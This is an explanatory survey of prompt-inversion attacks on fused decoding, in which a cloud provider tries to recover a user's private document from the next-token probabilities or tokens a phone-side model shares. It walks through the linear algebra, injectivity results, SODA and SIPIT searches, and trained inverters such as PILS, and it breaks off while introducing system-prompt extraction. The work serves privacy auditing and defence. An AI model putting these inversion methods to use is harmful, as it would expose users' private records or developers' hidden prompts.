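# Recovering private prompts from the next-token probabilities that small and large language models share when they decode together

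## How two models write one answer, and what the cloud sees

In fused decoding, two language models write a single answer together. One is small enough to run on the user's phone or laptop, where it reads a private document such as a medical record. The other is large, runs on a provider's servers, and gets only the user's question. At every step, the two models combine their predictions about what should come next, and the document itself stays on the device.

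Researchers proposed the arrangement to protect privacy. Its weakness is that the small model's predictions depend on the document it has read, and some trace of those predictions reaches the provider with every word. Prompt inversion means working backwards from a model's outputs to its hidden input. It already worked to a degree against single models when the early private fused-decoding systems appeared in 2024, but how well it works against two models that decode together is a newer question.

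### Tokens, probabilities and the decoding loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen2.5, a family of openly downloadable models used in many experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens.

Given some text, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

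pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2.00, 0.05 and 0.75. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.05 and 2.12, which add up to 10.56. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. This list, with one probability for each token, is the next-token distribution.

The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Slow Generating*, a study of how large and small models decode together, write the probability of a whole answer Y to an input X as a product over these steps:

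P(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | X, y₁) · p(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) · …

The X to the right of each bar matters for privacy because it is the entire input, and every distribution depends on it. Changing one word of a medical record generally shifts all 152,000 probabilities slightly at every step of the answer. A 200-token answer comes with 200 distributions, each a different function of the same record.

Full distributions are large, so systems often exchange only the top-K, the K tokens with the highest probability at that step. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the full Qwen2.5 vector at 607 kilobytes per token, against 516 bytes for the 64 most probable tokens and their probabilities. The top-K usually contains most of the probability, but it also exposes much of what is worth knowing about the user's input.

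### Why anyone splits the work

The most capable models do not fit on the devices where people keep their private data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, include phones, personal computers and small servers among the machines that cannot host them. Small models fit on these devices but know less and reason less well. If a user uploads a private document to a large model instead, the provider receives a copy and may keep it in its logs for a long time. The user could remove the sensitive parts first, but this tends to remove the information the question is about.

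The small model is allowed to read the private record, but the large model reasons better, so the hope is that combining them works better than using either alone. It seems to. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter small model with a 72-billion-parameter large one on medical multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a private passage. The pair answered 59.6% correctly, compared with 44.5% for the better of the two models alone. On everyday commonsense questions, the figures were 70.8% and 55.9%.

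Decoding with two models predates its use for privacy. *Fast and Slow Generating* covers three earlier methods. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, to save time. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model's preferences from a strong model's, to improve the text. Proxy tuning fine-tunes the small model and applies the resulting change in its predictions to the large model's predictions, to avoid training the large model. In most of these set-ups, both models get the same prompt. In the private version, both get the public query, but only the small model gets the private context.

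### The fusion rule, with one step worked through

The usual rule is a weighted average:

p_fuse = α · p_L + (1 − α) · p_S

Here p_L is the large model's next-token distribution, p_S is the small model's, and the fusion weight α sets the large model's share. α ranges from 0, where the large model has no influence, to 1, where the private context has none. The averaging runs token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary, which in practice has meant using pairs from one model family.

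An invented case shows what the rule does. An unconscious patient arrives at a hospital, and a doctor asks which drug to give first: naloxone, glucose or thiamine. Treat each name as a single token and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The large model has only the question, and leans towards glucose. The small model has also read the patient's record, which mentions very slow breathing and pinpoint pupils. Those are signs of an opioid overdose, and naloxone reverses opioids. With α = 0.3:

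| Next token | Large model, p_L | Small model, p_S | 0.3 · p_L + 0.7 · p_S | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naloxone | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.06 + 0.49 | 0.55 |
| glucose | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 + 0.07 | 0.22 |
| thiamine | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 + 0.14 | 0.23 |

The large model alone would have written "glucose", but the private record changed the fused answer to "naloxone". With these numbers, "naloxone" ranks first for any weight α below two thirds.

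A value of 0.3 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues chose it for their 2026 audit after trying alternatives, and it means that 70% of every fused distribution comes from the model that has read the private context. This is to be expected, since that model needs most of the weight when the answer depends on the context.

*CoSteer* (2025), from researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, steers the large model instead of averaging its probabilities with the small model's. At each step, the device runs the small model twice, with and without the user's personal context, and uses the difference in log-probabilities to adjust the large model's. In the simplest version, with one round of adjustment per token, this amounts to multiplying each token's probability under the large model by a power of the ratio of the small model's probability with the context to its probability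 without it, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Tokens that the context makes more likely gain probability, while tokens it doesn't affect keep roughly the weight the large model gave them. This raises the same privacy question as averaging, because the chosen token still depends on something the cloud is not supposed to know.

### Where the fusion happens

Either machine can compute the average, and the choice determines what the other one receives. Cloud-side fusion generates each token in the following steps.

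1. The device runs the small model on the public query, the private context and the answer so far, and uploads p_S (or its top-K) to the cloud.
2. The cloud runs the large model on the public query and the answer so far, which gives p_L.
3. The cloud computes the fused distribution and picks the next token.
4. The cloud sends that token to the device, and both sides append it to the answer.

In edge-side fusion the probabilities travel the other way.

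1. The cloud runs the large model on the public query and the answer so far, and sends p_L to the device.
2. The device runs the small model on the same text plus the private context, which gives p_S.
3. The device computes the fused distribution and picks the next token.
4. The device sends only that token back, and both sides append it to the answer.

In the hospital example, a cloud that does the fusing receives the small model's probabilities, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), directly. Comparing them with the cloud model's own, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), shows that something on the device made naloxone 3.5 times as likely. The small model's probabilities also show how it ranked the two drugs left out of the answer.

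With edge-side fusion the cloud receives much less, only the word "naloxone", but it can still learn something about the small model's probabilities. If the cloud knows that α is 0.3 and that the device always takes the top fused token, then it knows that 0.06 + 0.7 · p_S(naloxone) was at least 0.15 + 0.7 · p_S(glucose). The small model must therefore have given naloxone a probability at least about 0.13 higher than glucose. Each token the cloud receives gives one such inequality for every rival token.

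In edge-side fusion, the large model's own predictions are a second channel for private information, and one that is easier to overlook. The model predicts each token from the answer so far, which the private context has shaped. Once the text reads "naloxone, because the patient's", a capable model will rank "breathing" and "pupils" near the top, even though the patient's record is not in its input. The cloud can read these guesses directly from the large model's distribution. The 2026 audit therefore counts the large model's own top-K tokens as part of what edge-side fusion exposes.

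*CoSteer* uses the edge-side design. The cloud sends its logits to the device, which does the steering, picks the token and sends only that token back. The paper calls this a "strict privacy boundary" because the cloud never receives the personal context, the small model's logits or the differences between them. That description is too strong, because the device uses the private context to pick every token it sends, so the tokens can still reveal something about that context. Yuan and colleagues similarly note that edge-side fusion in general keeps local probabilities off the network but offers no formal bound on what the answer reveals, and that it requires a round trip for every token.

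Fused decoding differs from splitting one model's layers between machines. In a split model, each machine passes intermediate activations (the long vectors of numbers inside the network) to the next, and the machines share no probabilities until the end. These activations also leak the prompt. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recovered up to 88.4% of prompt tokens from the activations of a 65-billion-parameter model divided among four participants.

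### The honest-but-curious cloud

Work on this leak mostly assumes an honest-but-curious cloud provider. Such a provider follows the protocol by running the large model properly, returning true probabilities and not tampering with the answer. But it keeps what it receives and tries to infer the private context from it. This is a mild assumption, because nobody has to break into anything and the service looks normal to the user.

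By the end of an answer, the cloud has the public query, its own model, the answer, and a sequence of either uploaded distributions or tokens, depending on where the fusion took place. The transcript is everything the cloud receives while the two models write the answer. The private context can appear in the transcript without appearing in the answer. This can happen when the small model uploads its probabilities or when it drafts text for the cloud to check.

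The published threat models differ on whether the cloud knows the small model, which can matter a good deal. The 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues lists the cloud's own parameters among the things the cloud can use but doesn't mention the small model's. Yuan and colleagues assume that the cloud knows both models. The second assumption seems safer, since the small models in these experiments are public downloads. Part of the gap between (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) may be unrelated to the patient, because small and large models often make different predictions. A cloud with its own copy of the small model can run it on the public query alone and see how much of the gap remains. It can also guess at a record, feed the guess to the copy, and check whether the output matches what the device sent.

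Yuan and colleagues also consider a malicious cloud, which may return any distributions it likes instead of the large model's real ones. In edge-side fusion, such a provider could choose p_L to make the device's next token as informative as possible. A defence that works only against an honest provider does not cover this case.

### CoGenesis and the case for not worrying

*CoGenesis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2024) presented an early system of this kind. It came from much the same team as *Fast and Slow Generating*, but this Zhang is not the one who leads the 2026 audit. The task was to write a personalised email, speech or proposal that reflected the user's profile, past texts and activity on their devices. The team had GPT-4 invent about 1,500 users for training and validation and some 200 for testing, and added two public collections of emails and paper abstracts.

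CoGenesis comes in two variants. In the first, the large model turns the general instruction into a short outline, and the small model writes the text from the outline and the private context, so nothing derived from the context needs to go back to the cloud. Only the second variant uses fused decoding. At each step, a small neural network takes the top 10 logits from both models and outputs a weight w, and the fused distribution is w · p_S + (1 − w) · p_L. Here w is the small model's weight, so it corresponds to 1 − α, but it changes from token to token, unlike a fixed α. The team found that the large model mostly shaped the outline of the text, while the small model had more influence on most tokens.

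GPT-4-turbo, which was given the user's context, graded the results. The table gives its overall scores on the invented users for the three model pairs the team fused.

| Large / small model | Large, no context | Small, fine-tuned, with context | Fused | Large, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B / TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.74 | 7.42 | 7.76 | 7.78 |
| Qwen 72B / 1.8B | 3.70 | 7.44 | 8.12 | 8.38 |
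| Qwen1.5 72B / 1.8B | 5.86 | 8.08 | 8.28 | 8.70 |

Fusion scores much higher than the large model without context, 8.12 to 3.70 for the middle pair. But most of that gain comes from the small model, once the team had fine-tuned it on the task. Fusion adds between 0.20 and 0.68 points to the small model's score. The learned weights contributed to this, since simply averaging the two models gave 7.76 instead of 8.12 for the middle pair. On the emails and abstracts, the effect of fusion on the overall score ranged from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 0.48, depending on the pair, and the middle pair's separate score for personalisation fell on both. Human annotators compared that pair's fused texts with those of the small model alone, and preferred the fused text in 32 of 50 comparisons and the small model's in 13, with 5 ties. The benefit to weigh against a leak is therefore real but moderate.

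Zhang and colleagues begin their security argument with the fact that the user's context never leaves the device. They acknowledge that this might not be enough, citing work that reconstructed prompts from next-token distributions, but they consider the risk small for two reasons. The rate of exact reconstruction in that work was "discouragingly low", and because CoGenesis uses only the top-k logits for each token, the effort needed to reconstruct a prompt would be "prohibitively high". They conclude that the method is "sufficiently secure" and that encryption or added noise could strengthen it further.

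Neither reason is very good. Exact match counts a reconstruction with one wrong word as a failure, but someone can learn what a patient suffers from without recovering the exact wording. The argument about the resources an attack would need includes no estimate and no attempted attack on CoGenesis. It also considers how little each token reveals without considering the total across a response. Responses typically ran to more than 500 tokens, so at 10 logits per step, one response produces over 5,000 token-score pairs, all computed from the same private context. The 2026 audit later recovered a substantial part of its private passages just by prompting the cloud's own model, although it used up to 100 tokens per step, compared with 10 in CoGenesis.

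The CoGenesis paper leaves unclear which machine runs the weighting network, and therefore what each side sends to the other. The worry about reconstruction from top-k logits makes sense only if the small model's logits reach the cloud. But in a side experiment with shorter collaboration, the paper describes uploading the first few tokens of the response, which sounds more like edge-side fusion. Later authors have mostly assumed that the logits go to the cloud. The 2026 audit classifies CoGenesis as cloud-side, and Yuan and colleagues write that it "uploads local signals". Wang and colleagues place the outline variant among methods that keep all private information on the device, and the logit variant under selective disclosure.

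### From experiments to products

None of these papers reports a product that uses fused decoding with private context. *CoSteer* has Huawei co-authors and a section on practical deployment, but its results come from experiments with openly available models. Yuan and colleagues leave a live deployment to future work. The closest commercial system in Wang and colleagues' survey is Apple Intelligence, which they say processes sensitive data on the device and sends only abstracted information to the cloud. The two models divide the work, and nothing in the description suggests that they combine probabilities token by token.

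Part of the reason may be practical. The protocol that Yuan and colleagues propose requires the provider to return the top-K log-probabilities at each step, continue from text that the client supplies, and keep a cache so that the server does not reread the whole text every time. Software for serving open-weight models supports all three, but commercial interfaces currently support only some. The two models also normally need a shared vocabulary, so the user's small model would have to come from the same family as the provider's large one. *CoSteer* avoids this by matching the tokens that two vocabularies have in common, or by working on bytes instead of tokens.

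## What mathematics says a next-token distribution can reveal

A small model computes each of its 152,000-entry distributions from a much shorter list of numbers, the final hidden state h. The network produces h at the last position of the text, after processing everything before it. The length of h is the model's hidden size, D. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) gives D as 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. The two small models in the 2026 audit are Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a D of 1,536, and Llama-3.2-3B, with a D of 3,072.

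The private context can affect the next token only through these D numbers. The cloud's problem can therefore be split into recovering h from the probabilities and recovering the private context from h.

### From the probabilities back to the hidden state

Every token i in the vocabulary has its own list of D weights, wᵢ, which the model learned in training. Together these lists form the unembedding matrix, W. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the entries of wᵢ and h pairwise and adds up the results, which gives the dot product wᵢ · h. The whole distribution is then p = softmax(Wh). In logarithms:

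log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log S

Here S is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. It depends on h in a complicated way, but it is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

The right-hand side is linear in h. Comparing D tokens with one reference token, which takes D + 1 log-probabilities, gives D linear equations in D unknowns. These equations have a single solution as long as none of them follows from the others.

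*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves this more abstractly by treating the set of probability distributions as a vector space on which softmax acts linearly, and uses the result to compress distributions before feeding them to a trained inverter. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) had already shown the underlying fact that D entries of a distribution determine all the others once an attacker has collected enough full outputs from the same model. It used the same structure to estimate the hidden size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

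A toy model with D = 2 and four tokens shows the algebra at work. Suppose that h = (1, 0.5).

| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.295 | −1.221 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.721 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.486 | −0.721 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.040 | −3.221 |

An observer sees the log-probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 4. Token 1's log-probability minus token 4's is 2.0, which must equal 2h₁, so h₁ = 1. Token 2's minus token 4's is 1.5, which must equal h₁ + h₂, so h₂ = 0.5. Token 3's log-probability would add no information, because it must exceed token 4's by 2h₁ + h₂ = 2.5.

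An observer who doesn't know W can't do the last step, but still has the pair (2.0, 1.5). This pair is h transformed by a linear map that loses no information and stays the same for every token of the answer, so the observer has recovered h "up to a linear map". A cloud operator who has downloaded the small model knows W and can invert the map to get h.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 1,537 of the 152,000 log-probabilities are enough. Cutting an upload to its top 2,000 would therefore probably hide nothing about h.

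### What a top-K upload leaves open

K probabilities give only K − 1 differences, and so K − 1 linear equations. If the toy device uploads probabilities for just its top two tokens, 3 and 1, the cloud can calculate that h₂ = 0.5, but the difference gives no information about h₁.

At K = 100, the cutoff used for most of the 2026 audit's results, the cloud gets 99 linear equations for the 1,536 unknowns of the Qwen model. It can also get two nonlinear equations. One comes from the total probability of the missing tokens, which the cloud knows if the device hasn't rescaled the probabilities. The other comes from the normalisation that nearly all current models apply to the hidden state just before the final layer. This places the hidden state on a sphere, or on a stretched sphere after a learned rescaling, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant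 Signature*. The two extra equations would settle the toy case, but they leave more than 1,400 dimensions of the real h undetermined. Later answer tokens don't close the gap, because each brings a new hidden state with 1,536 unknowns and only 99 more linear equations.

The private context may still be recoverable. The attacker only needs to find the text, and h must be one of the points in the 1,536-dimensional space that some text produces. A few dozen equations may rule out every candidate text but one, even though they would be too few to determine h if it could be any vector in that space.

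Skapars and colleagues have evidence for this from SODA, their method that needs the model's weights. It starts with an even blend of all tokens at each position of the unknown prompt, then adjusts the blend by gradient descent until the model's outputs match the observed ones. They ran it on TinyStories-33M, a very small model with D = 768, using prompts of one to three random tokens. The table shows the percentage of prompts they recovered exactly.

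| Logits seen per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 10 | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

The top 100 logits at a single step give only 99 linear equations for 768 unknowns, but they were enough to recover 91.8% of the prompts. The slight drop along the bottom row must come from the search, since more output can't contain less information. The top-10 results also weaken CoGenesis's argument that exchanging only a few logits makes reconstruction impractical, although a three-token prompt is much shorter than a user's profile and past emails.

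If the device sends the identities of its top tokens without their probabilities, the equations become inequalities. In the toy case, if token 3 ranks first and token 1 second, the cloud can infer that h₁ > h₂ > 0. This confines h to a wedge of the plane but doesn't determine its exact position, since doubling h would leave the ranking unchanged. A real top-100 set implies about 15 million such inequalities per step, many of them redundant. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues reconstruct private contexts from token identities alone, so in cloud-side fusion their attack doesn't use the numerical values that the cloud also receives.

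### Why averaging first doesn't help

A designer might have the device compute the fused distribution and upload that, so that the small model's own probabilities never leave the device. Against a cloud that knows α, this protects nothing. The cloud knows p_L, because its own model produced it, and can rearrange the fusion rule:

p_S = (p_fuse − α · p_L) / (1 − α)

In the hospital example, the fused probabilities were 0.55 for naloxone, 0.22 for glucose and 0.23 for thiamine, with α = 0.3. Subtracting the large model's share leaves 0.49, 0.07 and 0.14, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the small model's exact probabilities. The same calculation works for any subset of tokens, so a top-K cut of the fused distribution reveals p_S for those K tokens.

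The division magnifies any rounding error in the upload, by a factor of 1.4 at α = 0.3 and 10 at α = 0.9. Keeping α secret would be a weak defence. Because no probability can be negative, the cloud can tell from the glucose figure alone that α is at most 0.22 / 0.5 = 0.44. A cloud that knows W and has more than D + 1 probabilities can narrow α further, because a wrong α will generally give log-probabilities that no hidden state could have produced.

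### Different prompts give different hidden states

The other half of the problem is getting from h to the text. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the main result here. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, with random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent training steps. With probability one, any two different prompts within the model's length limit give different final hidden states at their last token.

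The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The transformer's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving them the same hidden state. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once. The last step is to show that training keeps this probability at zero.

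They also looked for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same last-token state in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

Together with the linear result, this means that a full distribution determines h, and h determines the input. The input consists of the private context, the public query and the answer so far, and the cloud already has the last two. In exact arithmetic, a single uploaded distribution therefore almost surely identifies the entire private context, however long it is.

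### What rounding changes

Computers round numbers, so two distinct hidden states could become identical. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) works out how much disturbance injectivity can tolerate. For a given set of prompts, no two hidden states can merge if rounding moves each one by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using samples from a pool of 100,000 texts, no collisions appeared in full precision or with the hidden states rounded to 8 bits per number, and a few appeared at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they had rounded the model's weights instead, which gives a slightly different model whose hidden states are still precise.

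Some long inputs must produce the same state. At 16 bits per number, a state of 1,536 numbers has 24,576 bits, and specifying one token from Qwen's vocabulary takes about 17.2 bits. Beyond roughly 1,430 tokens, there are more possible token sequences than possible states. But nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and ordinary prose is much more predictable, so this doesn't force two plausible medical records to share a state.

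Rounding also affects the step from probabilities to h. When two tokens have almost the same weights, the difference between their log-probabilities carries little information about h, and a small error in that difference can cause a large error in the solution. Nazir and colleagues found that their inverter worked better with D + 100 random tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary, and they suspect near-duplicates of this kind are the reason. Hardware also adds errors. In their 2024 work, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface returned slightly different probabilities for the same query, which they thought might come from copies of the model running on different machines. A cloud that compares the output of its own copy of the small model with a phone's uploads has to allow for such discrepancies.

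Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic they reveal logits only up to a common shift. Rounding occasionally reveals more. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) use the rounding of 32-bit numbers to recover the shift from services that let users add biases to chosen tokens. Their attack recovers a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries, each returning one token. It adds little to the danger in fused decoding, because it has to repeat the same step many times with different biases, which an honest cloud never does, and a cloud that has h and W can compute the logits directly.

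### Why recovery is still hard

Nikolaou and colleagues used their theorem to build SIPIT, an attack that recovers prompts exactly from hidden states. A transformer's hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million tries, compared with up to 10⁹⁴ for guessing the whole prompt at once.

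SIPIT recovered all 100 GPT-2 test prompts without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower method and recovered 97.5% of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly. That method failed mostly on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy because a reader can usually understand sensitive information, such as a diagnosis, without the function words.

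The cloud in fused decoding can't run either attack, because both need a hidden state for every position of the prompt. A provider in a split-model system has those states, so Qu and colleagues could recover most of a prompt in that setting. In fused decoding, the device sends only functions of the states at answer positions. Each of these depends on the whole private context, so the cloud can't check the first word of the record before guessing the second. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

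In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct a passage from one last-token state, and recovered about half the words of 16-token Wikipedia passages. With Llama-3.2-3B, their word-overlap score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256, although the reconstructions mostly stayed on topic. They had an advantage over the cloud because they read a middle layer, which fused decoding doesn't expose. But they used only one state, while the cloud receives information at every step of the answer.

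SODA, which works from outputs alone, also fails as prompts get longer. On Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered 93.8% of random prompts with three tokens, 14.0% of those with six and none with nine. Natural sentences were easier, but the longest that Skapars and colleagues recovered had 17 tokens. The search fails at lengths where the outputs almost certainly still contain the information needed to recover the prompt.

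The same distinction applies to edge-side fusion. The large model's top-K tokens, which the audit counts as exposure, contain no information beyond the query and the answer, since the cloud computes them from those two. But they make the answer's information easier to extract, which is what matters to a user worried about what a provider can find out in practice.

Checking a guess is far easier than finding one. The cloud can test a guessed record on its own copy of the small model. Injectivity means that a wrong guess will almost surely fail to match a full distribution, apart from rounding, and Skapars and colleagues report no false positives when SODA had logits to match. The difficulty of recovering a record therefore depends heavily on what the cloud already knows. If it has the standard wording of a hospital form and lacks only a one-token drug name, it needs to try at most 152,000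 candidates.

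## Inverters trained on a single model's probabilities

The search method of Skapars and colleagues starts over for every prompt and rarely succeeds on prompts longer than about ten tokens. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance by training a second model, called an inverter, to guess prompts from outputs. Building an inverter takes three steps.

1. The attacker collects a large number of prompts like the ones they hope to recover.
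2. They run the target model (the one under attack) on each prompt and record the next-token distributions it produces.
3. They train an encoder-decoder on these pairs. The encoder turns the recorded distributions into vectors, the decoder writes text from those vectors, and training adjusts both to make the true prompts more probable.

Once trained, the inverter can invert a new output in a single run. The basic method requires only the target's outputs on prompts the attacker chooses, not its weights. The inverter also learns from training what prompts usually look like, so where the output leaves part of a prompt unclear, it fills in plausible wording that is sometimes wrong.

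### The first inverter

Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Model Inversion* (November 2023). They first checked whether a next-token distribution retains information about words much earlier in the text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, had GPT-4 replace one word near the start of each with a close synonym, and compared the distributions that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, produced before and after the swap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, which depends mostly on the most likely tokens, fell towards zero as the distance from the swapped word grew. But when they compared the stored 16-bit numbers bit by bit, differences remained. Much of the information about the original word was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

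The team then had to feed 32,000 probabilities into a network designed for text. They used T5-base, an encoder-decoder from Google with 222 million parameters, which represents each input token as a vector of 768 numbers. They took the logarithms of the probabilities, split the list into 42 pieces of 768, and passed each piece through its own small network. This produced 42 "pseudo-embeddings", vectors that the encoder can process as if they were tokens of text. In a smaller-scale test, compressing the distribution with a simple projection instead lowered the BLEU score from 38.5 to 4.1. BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale of 0 to 100.

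The inverter was trained on 2.33 million instructions from public collections, each limited to 64 tokens. On held-out instructions to Llama 2 7B, it recovered 26.6% of prompts exactly and reached a token F1 of 77.8. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that are in the guess. For the chat version, the figures were 23.4% and 75.8. On prompts from other sources, exact recovery from the base model fell to 10.5% for coding requests and 6.3% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

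The target model's size made almost no difference. BLEU scores stayed within about one point of each other across four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so a phone-sized model probably gains no protection from being small. Increasing the inverter's size from 60 million to 738 million parameters had a larger effect, raising BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8. Morris and colleagues did not try a larger inverter, but an attacker today easily could.

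They also tried to improve each guess by feeding it back to the inverter, along with the distribution the target model produced from it. Five rounds of correction gave a slightly lower BLEU score than one round, although checking guesses against the real output should help in principle.

### What the inverter gets wrong

The reconstructions usually had the right topic and sentence structure but often the wrong names. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck, whose *Of Mice and Men* came out in 1937, won the Nobel Prize that year. The inverter produced a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The raw probabilities did not favour either title.

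Morris and colleagues measured this weakness by inserting personal details from two collections of biographies into instruction templates. The table gives the range of exact recovery across the two collections and the base and chat models.

| Detail | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Country | 76–87 |
| Nationality | 32–65 |
| Month | 8–18 |
| Day | 7–14 |
| First name | 3–6 |
| Surname | 1–2 |

The examples suggest that the inverter missed surnames because the answers didn't depend on them. A typical country prompt was "State the capital city of Uzbekistan", where the answer depends entirely on the country. A typical surname prompt was an arithmetic problem about someone called Qahtani buying loaves of bread, which the inverter turned into one about Sally buying sweets and chips. The buyer's name has no bearing on the answer. If this pattern is general, the most exposed details are those the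 answer depends on, and in fused decoding those are the private evidence. The missing surname may not protect the user much either, since a provider often knows whose account it is serving.

### Many steps instead of one

The 2023 inverter, which later papers call logit2text, takes as input the distribution at a single step. Adding more steps in the same format would be computationally demanding, since 32 steps would take 1,344 pseudo-embeddings. Nazir and colleagues avoided this in June 2025 with PILS ("prompt inversion from logprob sequences"), which relies on the result that a few thousand log-probabilities determine the target model's hidden state up to a linear map. Each step becomes one vector, about as long as that hidden state. A small adapter network converts it to the size T5 expects, and the encoder processes the sequence of vectors as it would a sentence.

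With one step, PILS recovered 27.0% of held-out instructions on base Llama 2, about the same as logit2text's 26.6%. This suggests that the compression loses nothing important and that the later gains come from the additional steps. The table shows exact recovery in percent, including results for output2prompt, a 2024 inverter that reads only text. The two numbers after PILS are the steps used in training and in testing.

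| Target | Inverter | Instructions | Code requests | Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | logit2text | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | output2prompt | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 16/32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | PILS, 32/64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 | PILS, 16/32 | 51.2 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | PILS, 16/32 | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

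The largest improvement is on code requests to Llama 2 Chat, from 17% with the best earlier inverter to 60% with the new one. The new inverter had not trained on that collection of requests, so it had learned more than the patterns specific to its training prompts.

Nazir and colleagues think the extra steps help because models tend to repeat their prompts as they answer. As they added steps, the inverter could recover some prompt words only once the answer reached a related word. In one case, it recovered "afraid" after the model wrote "fear". Base models often repeat the prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it, which would explain why base models are generally easier to invert.

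Inverters recovered 21.6% of code requests from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 56.7% from Llama 2 Chat in the same set-up. The team suspects that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training made the difference. That may be right, but they also trained the Llama 3 inverter for only 50 passes over the data instead of 100, which may explain some of the difference. Knowing the cause would be useful because the small models used in fused-decoding experiments are mostly closer in age to Llama 3 than to Llama 2.

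A cloud provider could easily afford the attack. The recorded outputs for two million prompts at 16 steps took up more than 500 gigabytes, and training took about a week on four workstation graphics cards.

### Hidden system prompts

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It resembles the private context in fused decoding more closely than an ordinary instruction does, because the attacker knows the question and is trying to recover the hidden text that precedes it.

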